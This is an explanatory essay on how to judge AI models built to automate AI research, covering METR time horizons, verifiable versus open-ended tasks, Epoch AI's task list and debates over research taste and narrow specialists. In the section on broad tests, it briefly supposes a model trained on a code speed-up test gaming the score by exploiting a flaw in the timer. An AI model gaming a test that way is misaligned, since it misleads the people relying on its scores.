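# Judging models built to automate AI research by tests of research tasks

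## What it means to automate AI research and to test for it

AI research and development is the work of making better AI models. It includes having ideas, writing code, preparing data, running experiments, training models, analysing the results and deciding what to do next. People did all of this for most of the field's history, but AI companies now give a growing part of it to models they have built. An automation model is one that a company builds or chooses for this work.

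AI companies are open about heading toward automated AI research. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, says it hopes to have an automated AI researcher working under human supervision by March 2028. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, sets no date in *When AI builds itself*, but writes that it delegates more and more of AI development to AI systems and that this trend, taken far enough, leads to a system able to design its own successor. This delegation may already be speeding up progress. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had unusual access to Anthropic's internal data this autumn. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company's models are improving about twice as fast as before, though Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

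Outsiders have their own reasons to want good measurements. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), the report of an expert workshop, gives two: people would understand and control less of the research as models did more of it, and faster progress would leave everyone less time to notice and respond to problems.

### One improvement, from idea to training run

Suppose a researcher suspects that part of a language model's training is wasted on near-duplicate texts, and that a better filter would let the model learn more from the same computing power. Someone first has to pick this idea from among dozens. The next step is to write the filter, the software that applies it to a huge body of text, and a test that can detect whether the resulting model is better. The researcher then runs an experiment, training one small model on filtered text and another on unfiltered text.

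Suppose the first model does slightly better. The next step is to analyse whether the difference is real or comes from chance or a bug, and whether it is likely to hold for a model many times larger. Then someone decides whether to scale up and spend computing power that other projects could use. If the filter passes these steps, it goes into the core training run, the long and expensive run that produces the company's next main model, and engineers watch that run for crashes and odd behaviour. OpenAI stresses that capabilities advance only when all the steps go right together, so a good idea brings no gain if its code has a bug.

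Agents, meaning models that act over many steps with tools, now do much of the middle of this cycle. As of May 2026, Claude had written more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase. Agents also run and repair experiments. When a routine upgrade at Anthropic began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, an engineer gave Claude the problem with little explanation. Claude tested one setting at a time until it found the debugging flag responsible. The work took about two hours and would normally take two to three days.

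Results on analysis are more mixed. Anthropic collected 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken a wrong turn, showed models the work up to that point and asked for a next step. A separate Claude, which could see how the session ended, preferred the suggestion from the model Mythos Preview to the human's choice 64% of the time. This figure overstates the model's ability relative to the researchers', because the moments were chosen for the human's mistakes. On 127 other moments, where the researcher's move was already strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

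People still make the two big choices, which idea to pursue and whether to scale it up. When OpenAI sorted its agents' output by kind of work, using a task list from the research group Epoch AI, high-level planning made up a minimal fraction. This fits the division of labour that Toner and colleagues describe at most leading AI companies, where research engineers write code, fix bugs and keep experiments running, while research scientists form hypotheses, interpret surprises and allocate computing power. Agents have taken on much more of the engineers' work than of the scientists'.

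### Agents, scaffolds and evaluations

A language model on its own takes in text and produces text. It becomes an agent when software lets it act, see the result and act again. For example, an agent given a failing program can read the error message, edit the code and rerun the program until it works. The software around the model, called the scaffold, gives it tools, memory and instructions. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, is an example of a scaffold.

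Sources define "scaffold" and "harness" differently. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* uses "scaffold" and "agent harness" to mean the same thing. In *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right*, a glossary from the AI model-sharing platform Hugging Face, the harness makes the agent run, while the scaffolding is what the model works from, such as its instructions and tools. Researchers who test models mostly use "scaffold" for both together.

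An evaluation is a set of tasks with a scoring rule. SWE-bench Verified, for instance, consists of real problem reports from public software projects, and an agent passes a task if its change to the code makes the failing tests pass without breaking any others. Researchers call an evaluation a benchmark when many groups use it to compare models.

Anthropic points out that a score on such a test measures the model and the scaffold together. A weak result may therefore come from a poor scaffold around a good model. METR tries to guard against this by choosing and adjusting the scaffold on a small set of practice tasks before running the main set. It also runs each task six times, since the same agent may solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next.

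### Tasks a program can score, and tasks it cannot

A verifiable task is one whose result a program can score. Anthropic repeats one such test with each new model. It gives the model code that trains a small AI model and asks for the fastest version that still passes the correctness checks. The model rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again, much as a researcher would in a very small project. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speed-up of about 3 times in May 2025, and Mythos Preview reached about 52 times by April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times. These speed-ups depend heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, so they are good for comparing models with each other and with people, but a poor guide to how much faster a real training run would go.

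In an open-ended task, deciding what counts as success is part of the work. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published in November, presents the latest update of METR's tests, which includes one such task. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its own researchers scored the designs. They judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays an account in MIT Technology Review. No program could have made that judgment, because "useful" here means useful to people who know what they still need to find out.

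There is reason to expect models to be better at verifiable tasks, because much of the recent progress in coding and mathematics comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and training strengthens whatever led to success. This works well when a computer can check each attempt immediately. It is much harder to apply to choosing a research direction, because it may take a year to judge the choice, and people may still disagree about it then.

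The line between the two kinds can move, though. In April 2026 Anthropic published a project in which a group of agents worked on an unsolved safety question, whether a weak model can be trusted to supervise a stronger one. The people in charge had set a scale that ran from the weak supervisor's own performance to the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of that gap in about a week. The agents closed 97%, over 800 cumulative hours and for roughly $18,000 of computing power, and they designed every experiment themselves. The result did not carry over cleanly to production-scale models. The question was open, but people had already decided how to measure progress on it, and finding the right measure is a large part of a scientist's skill.

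Much real work is hard to treat that way. Toner and colleagues call a task "messy" if it has vague instructions, depends on a lot of context, involves other people or has a result that is hard to measure. Current evaluations include few such tasks because clean tasks are easier to write and score.

### How to read a time horizon

METR's time horizon is the best-known summary of what agents can do. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced it as the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes 50% of the time. A model with a two-hour time horizon should succeed about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours.

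METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. For most tasks METR pays skilled professionals to attempt the work and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs the agent on the same tasks and fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the human time. In a simple form, the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t is

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

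where h is the 50% time horizon and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. At t = h the formula gives exactly one half. The 80% horizon is the point where (t/h)^b equals one quarter, so with b = 1 a model with a 50% horizon of two hours has an 80% horizon of only thirty minutes. Anyone who needs dependable work should look at the shorter figure.

The time horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long an agent can run by itself. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks, and an agent's chance of success varies from task to task. GPT-5, an OpenAI model with a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded on around a third of the tasks of roughly that length, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. The human times come from people new to the project,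 whom METR compares to a new hire or a freelance contractor. Someone who knows the codebase would often be quicker.

METR's original paper found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Anthropic puts the more recent pace at roughly every four months, with horizons rising from four-minute tasks for Claude Opus 3 in March 2024 to twelve-hour tasks for Claude Opus 4.6 two years later. By May 2026, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had. The November update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones.

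There are reasons to be cautious in interpreting this growth in time horizons. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between tasks of 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. In a January note on the measure's limits, METR (2026) put the usual error at about a factor of two in each direction and reported that horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software. Real work may also be harder than test work within the same field. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that 80% horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores are 33 times longer than the one OpenAI reports for its internal work, and 41 times longer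 than Google's. This is one commentator's reconstruction, but a gap that large would remain even if the calculation contained considerable error.

### Helping researchers, doing their tasks, replacing them

"Automating research" can mean anything from helping a researcher to replacing one. A model helps when it explains an error or drafts a few lines of code and the researcher does the rest. It carries out a task when the researcher asks for, say, a comparison of two text filters and gets back a finished experiment. It replaces the researcher when it also decides that filters are worth studying and acts on what it finds, without human help. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar range, from AI as a source of hypotheses to whole teams of artificial researchers.

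The leading companies are now somewhere in the middle of this range. OpenAI announced in September that it had reached its goal of building an automated "research intern", a system that does well-defined research tasks under human direction. Over the preceding six months, more than half of its agents' successful tasks of four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. Anthropic compares the remaining progress to an employee's career. A newcomer gets a broken export button to fix, a more experienced engineer has to find out why the network slows under heavy load, and the most senior people decide what the team should build next quarter. Claude can often do the experienced engineer's job when given a goal, but Anthropic still finds large gaps in its ability to choose one.

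Each degree of automation needs its own test. Testing whether a model helps researchers requires measuring their work with and without it. An agent that carries out tasks can be tested on its own. A test of whether a model can replace researchers would also have to include choosing what to work on, which is the hardest part to score.

### Broad tests or tests of the job

A model built to automate AI research can be judged by broad tests of ability or by tests of research tasks. Toner and colleagues recommend tracking both, and leave open whether the systems that automate AI research will be narrow specialists or generally capable. A bolder view is that tests of research tasks are enough. On this view, a company that wants faster research may not care whether its model can plan a holiday or diagnose a rash, so it can turn researchers' tasks into an evaluation and build whatever model scores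 best.

That view combines three claims:

- A model can automate AI research without being good at most other things.
- A high score on tests of research tasks is good evidence that a model would do the actual research.
- A company can train and select models to raise those scores without ending up with models that merely beat the tests.

Someone can accept any one of these and reject the others. Perhaps a narrow specialist could do all of AI research, but the existing tests fail to identify it because they cover only the tidy parts. Chan and colleagues raise a similar worry that current benchmarks mainly cover software engineering, and that it is unclear how far good results on them turn into productivity inside a company. A test can also stop being good evidence once people start training models on it. If a model that has never trained on Anthropic's speed-up test makes the code run fifty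 times faster, it has shown real skill at optimising code. After months of training on the test, it might reach the same figure by exploiting a flaw in the timer.

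## Why skill at research tasks might be enough, and why it might not

The claim that a model can automate AI research without being good at most other things is usually the conclusion of a longer argument, which has four premises:

1. AI development is a bounded body of work that people do on computers.
2. Skill at this work does not require skill at unrelated jobs.
3. Doing the work better or faster speeds up AI progress.
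4. Faster progress can supply the missing abilities later.

If all four premises are true, a company loses little by ignoring for now how well its model handles law or medicine, because it can speed up research first and then use that research to teach the model those subjects. A company that cares only about the speed of research doesn't need to teach them at all. But none of the premises is about tests, so even if the argument is sound, it remains open whether a high score on research tasks shows that a model has the skill in question.

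### How the argument narrowed to one job

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good imagined a machine that could outdo people at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design better machines, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow. His reasoning depends only on the machine's skill at designing machines. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made this narrower argument in *II. From AGI to Superintelligence* (2024), part of his essay series *Situational Awareness*: "We don't need to automate everything—just AI research."

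Aschenbrenner argues that robotics is hard and biology needs laboratories, but researchers and engineers at the leading AI labs can do their whole job on a computer. Some of the biggest advances of the past decade were also very simple. The residual connection, for example, adds the input of part of a network to that part's output, so that it computes f(x) + x instead of f(x). Aschenbrenner expects millions of automated researchers to speed up AI research first and then to solve robotics and much else. He still thinks they will be very smart in general, and argues only that AI research can be automated before robotics is solved.

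*AI 2027* (2025), a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and colleagues, describes a more specialised model. An invented company trains Agent-1 to be "good at many things but great at helping with AI research". This strength comes from the company's deliberate focus on research skills and its own large body of code. Agent-1 remains bad at simple long tasks, such as beating a video game it has not seen before, but the company still makes algorithmic progress 1.5 times as fast with its help. Scott Alexander, a co-author, explains the appeal of automating research first in *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten. Doing so avoids most physical obstacles, such as the time it takes to build factories, and might happen before the public even has very good AI products.

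In *Slow takeoff for AI R&D, fast takeoff for everything else* (2025), the AI researcher Daniel Paleka argues that every lab serious about winning the AI race is already trying to automate its own job, AI research, and that other abilities matter for now only because they bring in money or talent. He divides the history of AI into three phases. At first, developers trained each system for a specific task. From about 2019 to 2023, they trained models on broad internet text, and the models improved at everything without developers targeting particular skills. Since then, progress has again depended on choosing particular skills and building the data to teach them.

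Paleka therefore predicts that automation will come fairly steadily to AI researchers, because labs are always working on automating their jobs, and more abruptly to teachers or novelists, whose work labs will take up later. He expects that for a year or two, public models will do much worse at jobs unrelated to AI research than they could with some effort. "One job" is an exaggeration, since labs also buy training material from other industries, but his exception for earning money covers much of that.

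### Two models and one lab

Imagine a lab that has to choose between two models, Scholar and Mechanic, which cost the same to run. Scholar answers 90% of the questions on a broad exam in law, medicine, history and physics, and completes 40% of a set of four-hour research tasks. Mechanic gets only 60% on the exam but completes 70% of the research tasks. Each researcher at the lab has ten such tasks a week, which would take 40 hours by hand. The researcher gives all ten to the model, spends half an hour checking each result and redoes the failures:

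Scholar: 10 × 0.5 + 6 × 4 = 29 hours

Mechanic: 10 × 0.5 + 3 × 4 = 17 hours

Mechanic saves each researcher 23 hours a week and Scholar saves 11, so the lab should choose Mechanic. A general ranking might well rate Scholar higher. Epoch AI warns that its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number, may give a low score to a specialised model that is very capable in its own field.

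The answer depends heavily on the assumption that each check takes half an hour. If Mechanic's mistakes are so hard to find that each check takes three hours, the researcher spends 30 hours checking and 12 redoing failures. The total of 42 hours is more than the work would take without a model. Scholar would take 54 hours, so the lab should then use neither for these tasks.

In other situations, the lab should prefer Scholar. If its next project is a medical model, someone has to judge which of two answers about a drug is better, and Mechanic may be unable to. The lab may also need a product to sell to the public next month. If the lab wants to do without the researcher altogether, the scores are not enough to choose between the models, because neither test required a model to decide what to work on.

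### Whether AI research is one bounded job

Aschenbrenner is right that researchers can do nearly all of this work on computers, but that does not mean anyone can list what the work consists of. Paleka, who is sympathetic to the argument, admits that a big research project contains a lot of "dark matter", work that fits no category when someone tries to break the project into tasks. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* takes full automation to cover the whole development cycle, so full automation would have to include this work.

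"Machine learning research" is also probably not a single skill. Some parts of it carry over from project to project. Someone who can recognise an unstable training run can do so whether the model is learning chess or contract law. But a researcher would need to know something about contracts to notice that a model had learned to write ones that earn high marks but that no client would sign.

Much of AI development now consists of teaching models particular subjects. In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Tom Reed (2026) gives the example of Mechanize, a company that builds training environments, which are simulated tasks where a model can practise and get a score. Mechanize says each environment comes from one engineer spending a week on one observed failure of a leading model. If much of the work is like that, jobs that seemed unrelated to AI research become part of its subject matter, and it is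 doubtful that a model built to automate that research can ignore them.

One possible reply is that setting a good exercise takes less expertise than solving it. A model could start by setting exercises it can barely solve, train on them, and then be able to set harder ones. This could improve the model a lot in subjects where a computer can check the answers. In other subjects, it might just make the model more confident in its wrong answers. The method would also use computing power on every new subject, so it might produce a collection of specialists rather than one model good at everything.

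The premise that skill at research tasks is enough seems safest for the parts of AI research with no outside subject matter, such as making training code faster, finding bugs or keeping thousands of chips busy. A model could excel at all of these without knowing anything about contracts, for example. The premise seems weakest for deciding what a good answer looks like in another profession.

### Whether abilities rise together

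A different worry is that Mechanic may never exist. Perhaps models that are good at research tasks are also good in general, in which case it matters little in practice whether we use broad tests or tests of the job.

Epoch AI compared how different benchmarks rank the same models, using rank correlation, which equals 1 when two benchmarks put the models in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated. Across more than a dozen benchmarks, the median correlation was 0.73. It was 0.79 for two benchmarks in the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. A model's rank in mathematics therefore predicts its rank in coding fairly well.

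These figures probably exaggerate the connection. Some pairs of benchmarks had only five models in common, and some benchmarks covered models released years apart. Nearly any test will rank a 2025 model above one from 2019, so two tests can produce similar rankings without measuring similar things. Even if the figures are accurate, a correlation of 0.68 means one ranking accounts for just under half of the variation in the other (0.68² ≈ 0.46). A lab choosing between two models released in the same month would learn much more by giving them research tasks.

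Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* looks for the structure behind the correlations. The analysis searches for a weighted sum of benchmark scores,

C = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ,

that captures as much as possible of the difference between models. Here each s is a model's score on one benchmark and each w is that benchmark's weight. If the benchmarks measured unrelated skills, no single sum would capture much. In fact the best one captures about half of the variance, and its weights are all positive, so a model that does well on it tends to do well across the board.

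The next most important sum is much smaller and only borderline significant. It gives positive weight to tests of agent tasks, such as operating a computer or doing office work, and negative weight to tests of vision and very hard mathematics. The five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Claude, and the five lowest all came from OpenAI. This fits Anthropic's focus on coding agents, which did not also make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics.

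Two quite different worlds could produce benchmark scores like these. In what Epoch AI calls the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on everything, and developers can only raise that ability. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate and developers have to work on each one, but they pay to improve them all because customers want them all. Epoch AI takes the Claude pattern as slight evidence for the contingent world, and the heavy spending on specialised training data as stronger evidence.

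Narrow automation models may be rare in both worlds. In the deep world, training a model for research also makes it good at law. In the contingent world, a lab could build a narrow model but has commercial reasons not to. Neither case shows that research requires broad ability. The correlations come from models that companies have chosen to build, and companies can also build narrow ones, such as AlphaGo, which beat the best human players at Go and could do nothing else. The evidence is also limited to models that are about a year old or older. If labs have concentrated on research since then, as Paleka expected, newer models might show a larger gap between research skills and other skills.

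### Taste, and work that no program can check

Researchers who doubt the argument often bring up taste. *AI 2027* uses the word to mean deciding what to study next, choosing which experiments to run and having an inkling of a new approach. Researchers make these judgments before they have the evidence, so the judgments are hard to list as tasks and hard to score.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, discussed the objection with readers of *AI systems are about to start building themselves*, an essay in his newsletter Import AI. One reader who does AI research expected models to take over much of a junior scientist's work within a few years, but not the choice of directions. There are far too many things to try for a lab to replace taste with brute search, and a creative researcher skips most of them, so this reader expected only a modest speed-up from models that lack creativity. Another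 reader guessed that the best researchers spend about 80% of their time selecting ideas and 20% carrying them out. If that guess is roughly right, models have so far automated the smaller part of the work.

Clark conceded that there is little evidence of AI producing insights that change a whole field, but replied that better engineering alone would still bring major changes. In *Revisiting bottlenecks in automated AI research*, a short post, a developer who worked on the coding abilities of Google's PaLM 2 describes testing new models by asking them to reproduce an old paper about evolving three-dimensional shapes. Models have become much better at the coding, but have not come up with simple, neat ideas like the one in the paper. The developer suspects that the lack of such ideas may not matter much for automated research.

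Whether research taste matters depends on where progress comes from. If most progress comes from thousands of small improvements that can each be tested in a day, a model with mediocre taste can make up for it by testing more ideas. If progress depends on a few unusual ideas, testing more of them helps much less. Aschenbrenner's examples of simple breakthroughs do not settle this. The formula f(x) + x is easy to write once somebody has shown that it works, but before that, a researcher had to judge it worth trying among a great many other short formulas.

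Aschenbrenner also thinks that models can acquire taste. He describes an intern at a leading lab who kept suggesting experiments whose results a senior researcher could predict without running them. The senior researcher had learned to do this from years of experiments, and a model could train on millions of experiments. Paleka is more cautious because evidence about whether an idea was good is sparse and arrives long afterward. Who is right depends on whether small, quick experiments predict the results of large, slow ones. If they do, a lab can train a model's taste on small experiments, but otherwise the model will learn to pick ideas that look good in those experiments and fail in the real training run.

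Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) raise a broader version of the problem in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and its performance on open-ended ones. Most evaluations of AI's ability to automate AI research use verifiable tasks, so scores can rise sharply while performance on open-ended research barely improves. When Kapoor and his colleagues first tested leading agents on open-ended research, expert reviewers firmly rejected the papers the agents produced.

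These three take AI seriously. The "missing quadrant" of their title is the position that AI could transform society and that human institutions will still set much of the pace. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and plan to repeat their tests with better models, so their first results show a gap as of 2026, not a permanent limit. But the gap is a problem for anyone who wants to judge an automation model by its scores, because the tasks that are easiest to score are also the easiest to train on.

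### Faster research with people, or research without them

The best reply to these objections is that people can supply what the model lacks. Labs already employ researchers with taste. If models do the rest of the work, those researchers can test more of their ideas, and research speeds up even though no model could do the research alone.

Paleka develops this reply in *AIs being bad at AI research says nothing about acceleration*. Instead of asking when a model can complete a whole research project, he looks for ways to shorten the time between a researcher's idea and its result. He lists the kinds of help that would do this:

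- turning instructions into code, whether they are detailed or vague
- working out what the researcher meant
- learning one researcher's intentions over time
- running experiments and fixing minor faults
- checking code for bugs and suspicious logic
- spotting anomalies in data
- watching experiments and raising the alarm when something goes wrong

None of this requires a model to have a good idea. The researcher who wants a better filter for training text would still think of the filter and decide whether to scale it up, but a bug that would have taken a week of their time might now take an hour.

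Paleka also argues that labs can train these skills without new discoveries in machine learning. The tasks take up a lot of researchers' time, and labs can fairly easily collect many examples of each and score the results. Since people do this work by typing, labs can also record their own researchers and train models to imitate them. He concludes that tests of whether AI can do research by itself are a poor guide to how fast a lab is accelerating.

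His title goes too far. A model that cannot run an experiment by itself will also need more supervision, and supervision takes time. But his main point has held up well. METR estimates that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before, even though research there is not yet fully automated and people still choose its directions.

Accelerating research and fully automating it require different things of a model. When people and models share the work, each step can go to whoever does it better. Acceleration therefore depends mostly on the model's strengths, and on whether its help saves more time than people spend instructing it and checking its results. A model that is excellent at debugging but hopeless at choosing projects can still do the debugging. Under full automation, the same model would also have to choose the projects and detect errors in its own results, so its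 weakest necessary skill would limit what it could achieve. Good scores on Paleka's tasks would be strong evidence that a model can accelerate research, but weak evidence that it can fully automate it.

Having humans do the work that models can't also has limits. Aschenbrenner accepts that if models automate 70% of the work, the remaining 30% soon becomes the bottleneck, and that the last 10% may be especially hard to automate. He guesses that this delays full automation by only a couple of years. In the fictional scenario *AI 2027*, a workforce equal to 50,000 of the best human coders, each working at 30 times normal speed, makes algorithmic progress only 4 times faster. The company in the scenario keeps its human engineers, partly because research taste has proved hard to train into models.

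In the scenario, the company uses its automated coders to build training environments for the skills that are still weak, including taste. The scenario assumes that this works, which is contested. Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress* says the whole forecast rests on a few assumptions, one of which is that very strong coding agents will mature into research agents. Aschenbrenner reports a related objection from a friend, James Bradbury, who asks why the tens of thousands of academics already doing machine learning research don't contribute more to the leading labs' progress, if more research effort speeds up progress so dramatically. Part of the answer may be that academics lack the labs' computing power and code. But automated researchers would also have to share a limited supply of computing power, so more of them will not bring proportionally more progress.

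A lab's speed therefore depends on more than the model. Paleka distinguishes four levels at which to look for automation: the model, the researcher, the lab and the economy. Tests of research tasks measure the model, and studies of productivity measure the researcher. He considers the lab the most informative level, because a lab can find out what is slowing it down, train models to help with that, and use the time it gains to make further improvements. When he wrote in 2025, he knew of no public study of a whole lab. METR's assessment of Anthropic is a step towards one.

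### Whether the other abilities would follow

That leaves the promise that faster research will supply the missing abilities later. Aschenbrenner and *AI 2027* both rely on this promise, since they predict that automated AI research will quickly lead to systems that outdo people at everything. A company with a model like Mechanic also relies on it if the company hopes to enter medicine next year.

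Reed thinks this will mostly fail. He argues that models get good at what they can practise, and that labs lack the material for practising most jobs. Programmers have left behind enormous amounts of code, which is the work itself. For most other jobs, the internet only has descriptions of the work and advice about it. Reed's example is Dominion, a popular board game with plenty of strategy advice online. Claude can write persuasively about the game, but it has learned how to produce advice that looks good rather than how to win.

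The usual answer is that automated researchers would invent methods that learn far more from each example. Reed replies that such methods don't help if there are no examples. He does not expect simulations to supply them, because a lab cannot simulate what customers will want before any customer has had the chance to choose. A system that learns quickly after deployment would not be enough either, he argues, because the lab would need a varied set of real problems to find out which way of learning works best. In his view, the missing data will come only from using AI throughout the economy, which takes years.

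Reed calls his own claims bombastic and admits that some are guesses. They are probably too strong for subjects where a computer can generate problems and check the answers. AlphaZero, the successor to AlphaGo, became superhuman at chess by playing against itself, without any human games. Reed's claims are more convincing for negotiation, management or care work, where success depends on how people react. Paleka agrees with Reed that the remaining abilities are specialised and that progress in one will not automatically bring the others. Yet he expects labs to automate other jobs quickly once they have automated their own. The two disagree about how much of the practice for those jobs a lab can create for itself.

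Reed's objection does not apply to the narrower ambition, because a lab can get faster at making training more efficient, or at building better coding agents, without any data from hospitals or boardrooms. But if he is right, faster AI progress could be limited to some skills. A lab could double the speed of its research and see the whole gain in coding, mathematics and AI research, while its model's skill as a manager or a nurse improved no faster.

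## Choosing which research tasks to test

Before a lab can test a model on AI research, someone has to write down what AI research consists of. If the lab skips this step and runs existing tests, it might mistake skill at writing code for skill at research, because most of those tests cover software engineering. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) calls this habit of measuring whatever is easiest to measure "streetlighting", and proposes a list of researchers' tasks as a remedy.

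### A list of what AI researchers do

Economists who study automation usually start from O\*NET, a US database that describes about 1,000 jobs and the tasks in each. *Indexing the Impact of AI within the O\*NET System* (Putka, Voss and Lewis, 2026) reviewed 19 major studies of AI's effect on work and found that most rely heavily on O\*NET. Such studies typically rate AI's effect on separate tasks or skills, then combine the ratings into a score for the whole job.

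The database is too coarse for AI research. Its closest entry is "Computer and Information Research Scientists", and the first task there is to "analyze problems to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software". That describes nearly everything an AI engineer does, so it doesn't help a test builder choose specific tasks. The lack of finer descriptions is understandable, because the database has to cover the whole US economy and the job of researcher at a leading AI lab is new and rare.

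In June 2026 three researchers at Epoch AI published a list for this one job, as their personal view and not the organisation's position. They drew on earlier studies and their own brainstorming, and arrived at over sixty tasks in six categories. The filter for near-duplicate training texts, the example from the start of this account, would pass through all six:

- Decide: someone chooses the filter over other ideas and gives it computing power.
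- Design: a researcher plans the comparison between filtered and unfiltered text.
- Build: an engineer writes the filter and prepares the two sets of text.
- Run: the team trains the two small models and keeps the machines working.
- Analyse: a researcher works out whether the difference between the models is real.
- Communicate: the team reports the result to the people who decide whether to scale up.

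Epoch AI split a research task whenever it thought AI might automate some parts much earlier than others. This is a good rule for anyone who builds tests, because a single score for "running experiments" would not distinguish a model that can only launch a training run from one that can also fix a run that goes wrong. Epoch AI also divided judgments of research taste, such as whether to scale up a particular training recipe, more finely because people disagree about how soon models will make them well.

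They decided against sorting the tasks by stage of model development, from pretraining to deployment, because tasks such as writing experiment code would appear under several stages and other tasks would fit none.

### Monitoring runs, and the scale from 0 to 5

The "run" category has three parts: monitoring runs, operating the hardware and keeping models available to users. Monitoring means watching training and evaluation runs, catching problems as they emerge and getting the run working properly again. Chan and colleagues say this is particularly tricky for large training runs, where engineers rely on rules of thumb and intervene on the fly.

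Epoch AI gives every task on the list a rating for how far current AI automates it:

| Rating | What AI does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing useful | All of the work |
| 1 | Helps occasionally, for example by looking something up or polishing a write-up | The work, much as before |
| 2 | Speeds up or improves parts of the task | Drive most of the work and review everything |
| 3 | Does large chunks under close direction | Make the decisions and put the pieces together |
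| 4 | Completes most of the task from a high-level request | Supervise, correct and approve |
| 5 | Does the task from end to end | Little or nothing |

At level 2, a model might write a program that plots the training error, while an engineer watches the plot and decides what to do. At level 4, an agent might watch the run overnight, find a failing machine and prepare a restart for an engineer to approve. At level 5, the agent could restart the run without an engineer's approval.

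Epoch AI calls the ratings quite subjective. They are also hard to average, because the step from 4 to 5 may take much longer than the step from 1 to 2. And they can't replace tests, because even with a perfect list of tasks, someone would still have to measure how well AI does each one.

Epoch AI expects that its list of research tasks misses some and misdescribes others, and asks researchers at the labs for corrections. A harder problem is that the list describes how people do research today. Automated researchers may not need to write memos for each other, so a model could fail at memos and still automate the research. New tasks may also appear, and future systems may make progress in ways that don't resemble human research. A lab should therefore not treat "level 5 on every task" as the definition of full automation.

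### What researchers said in 2024

Owen (2024) interviewed eight researchers for Epoch AI's *Automation of AI R&D*, asking about their work and which tests would show that AI could do it. They described a cycle from hypothesis to analysis, along with reading other people's work and communicating their own. Thinking of hypotheses was crucial but seemed to take little time. Engineering took much more, even for senior researchers with planning and management duties.

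All eight expected automation over the next five years to come mainly through engineering. From their answers, Owen judged that writing prototype code, debugging and monitoring runs would be easier to automate than high-level planning and interpreting results. Owen placed detailed experiment plans in between because the researchers disagreed about how formulaic such plans are. This ordering has held up well, but most of the eight were too cautious about the pace. Only the two most optimistic predicted that agents would carry out experiments from plain-language descriptions within five years. After two years, OpenAI announced its "research intern", which does roughly that under human direction.

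Owen also showed the researchers sample tests. In one, an agent had to replace a language model's attention mechanism, the part that relates each word to the others, with a "sparse" version that uses less computation, retrain the model, and measure the result. In another, it had to find a timing error in code that runs on graphics chips. Six of the eight researchers thought that AI able to pass such tests on its own would automate a substantial fraction of researchers' hours.

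Their individual estimates differed widely. In Owen's *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D* (2024), a summary of the same interviews, one researcher, who had spent at least a month on variants of sparse attention, says that a model able to do the attention task would automate 60% of their time. Another puts it at "hours or days in a multi-month project". The same test can represent most of one researcher's job and almost none of another's, so there is good reason to find out how a lab's researchers spend their time before choosing tests.

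The researchers also suggested testing whether an agent could respond to disappointing results with follow-up experiments, improve a dataset until models trained on it did better, or spot a training run that had gone wrong and propose a fix. None of them proposed a concrete test for organising training across many machines, although two stressed how important it was. Eight people cannot represent the whole field, and some of them worked at universities or nonprofits, but this gap suggests that vital work can lack an obvious test.

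### How OpenAI's agents spend their output

OpenAI used the 2026 list to sort its coding agents' output from January to August 2026, measured in tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. In January, most of the output was code for research and infrastructure. By August, every category had grown, with notable growth in technical help and monitoring runs.

The minimal share of tokens that went to high-level planning is weak evidence that people still plan the research, because planning would take up a small share even if agents did all of it. "Scale this experiment up" is four words, while the code for the experiment may run to thousands of lines. OpenAI's direct statement that people still plan the research is better evidence. Token counts are more useful for following one kind of work over time. For example, the rise in technical help fits reports that fewer researchers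 now come to the sessions where other teams help them fix their experiments.

### Hours, bottlenecks or ease of grading

A lab with a list of 60 tasks can't test them all equally well, so it has to take a sample. It can sample by hours, so that work which fills a quarter of researchers' time gets a quarter of the tests. This requires a record of how researchers spend their time. Owen called for such measurements in 2024, and Chan and colleagues propose software that would use AI to classify the activity on a researcher's screen. A lab without this record may instead count the tasks a model can do, but a model that can do 40 of the 60 still can't do most of the work if the other 20 fill most of the week.

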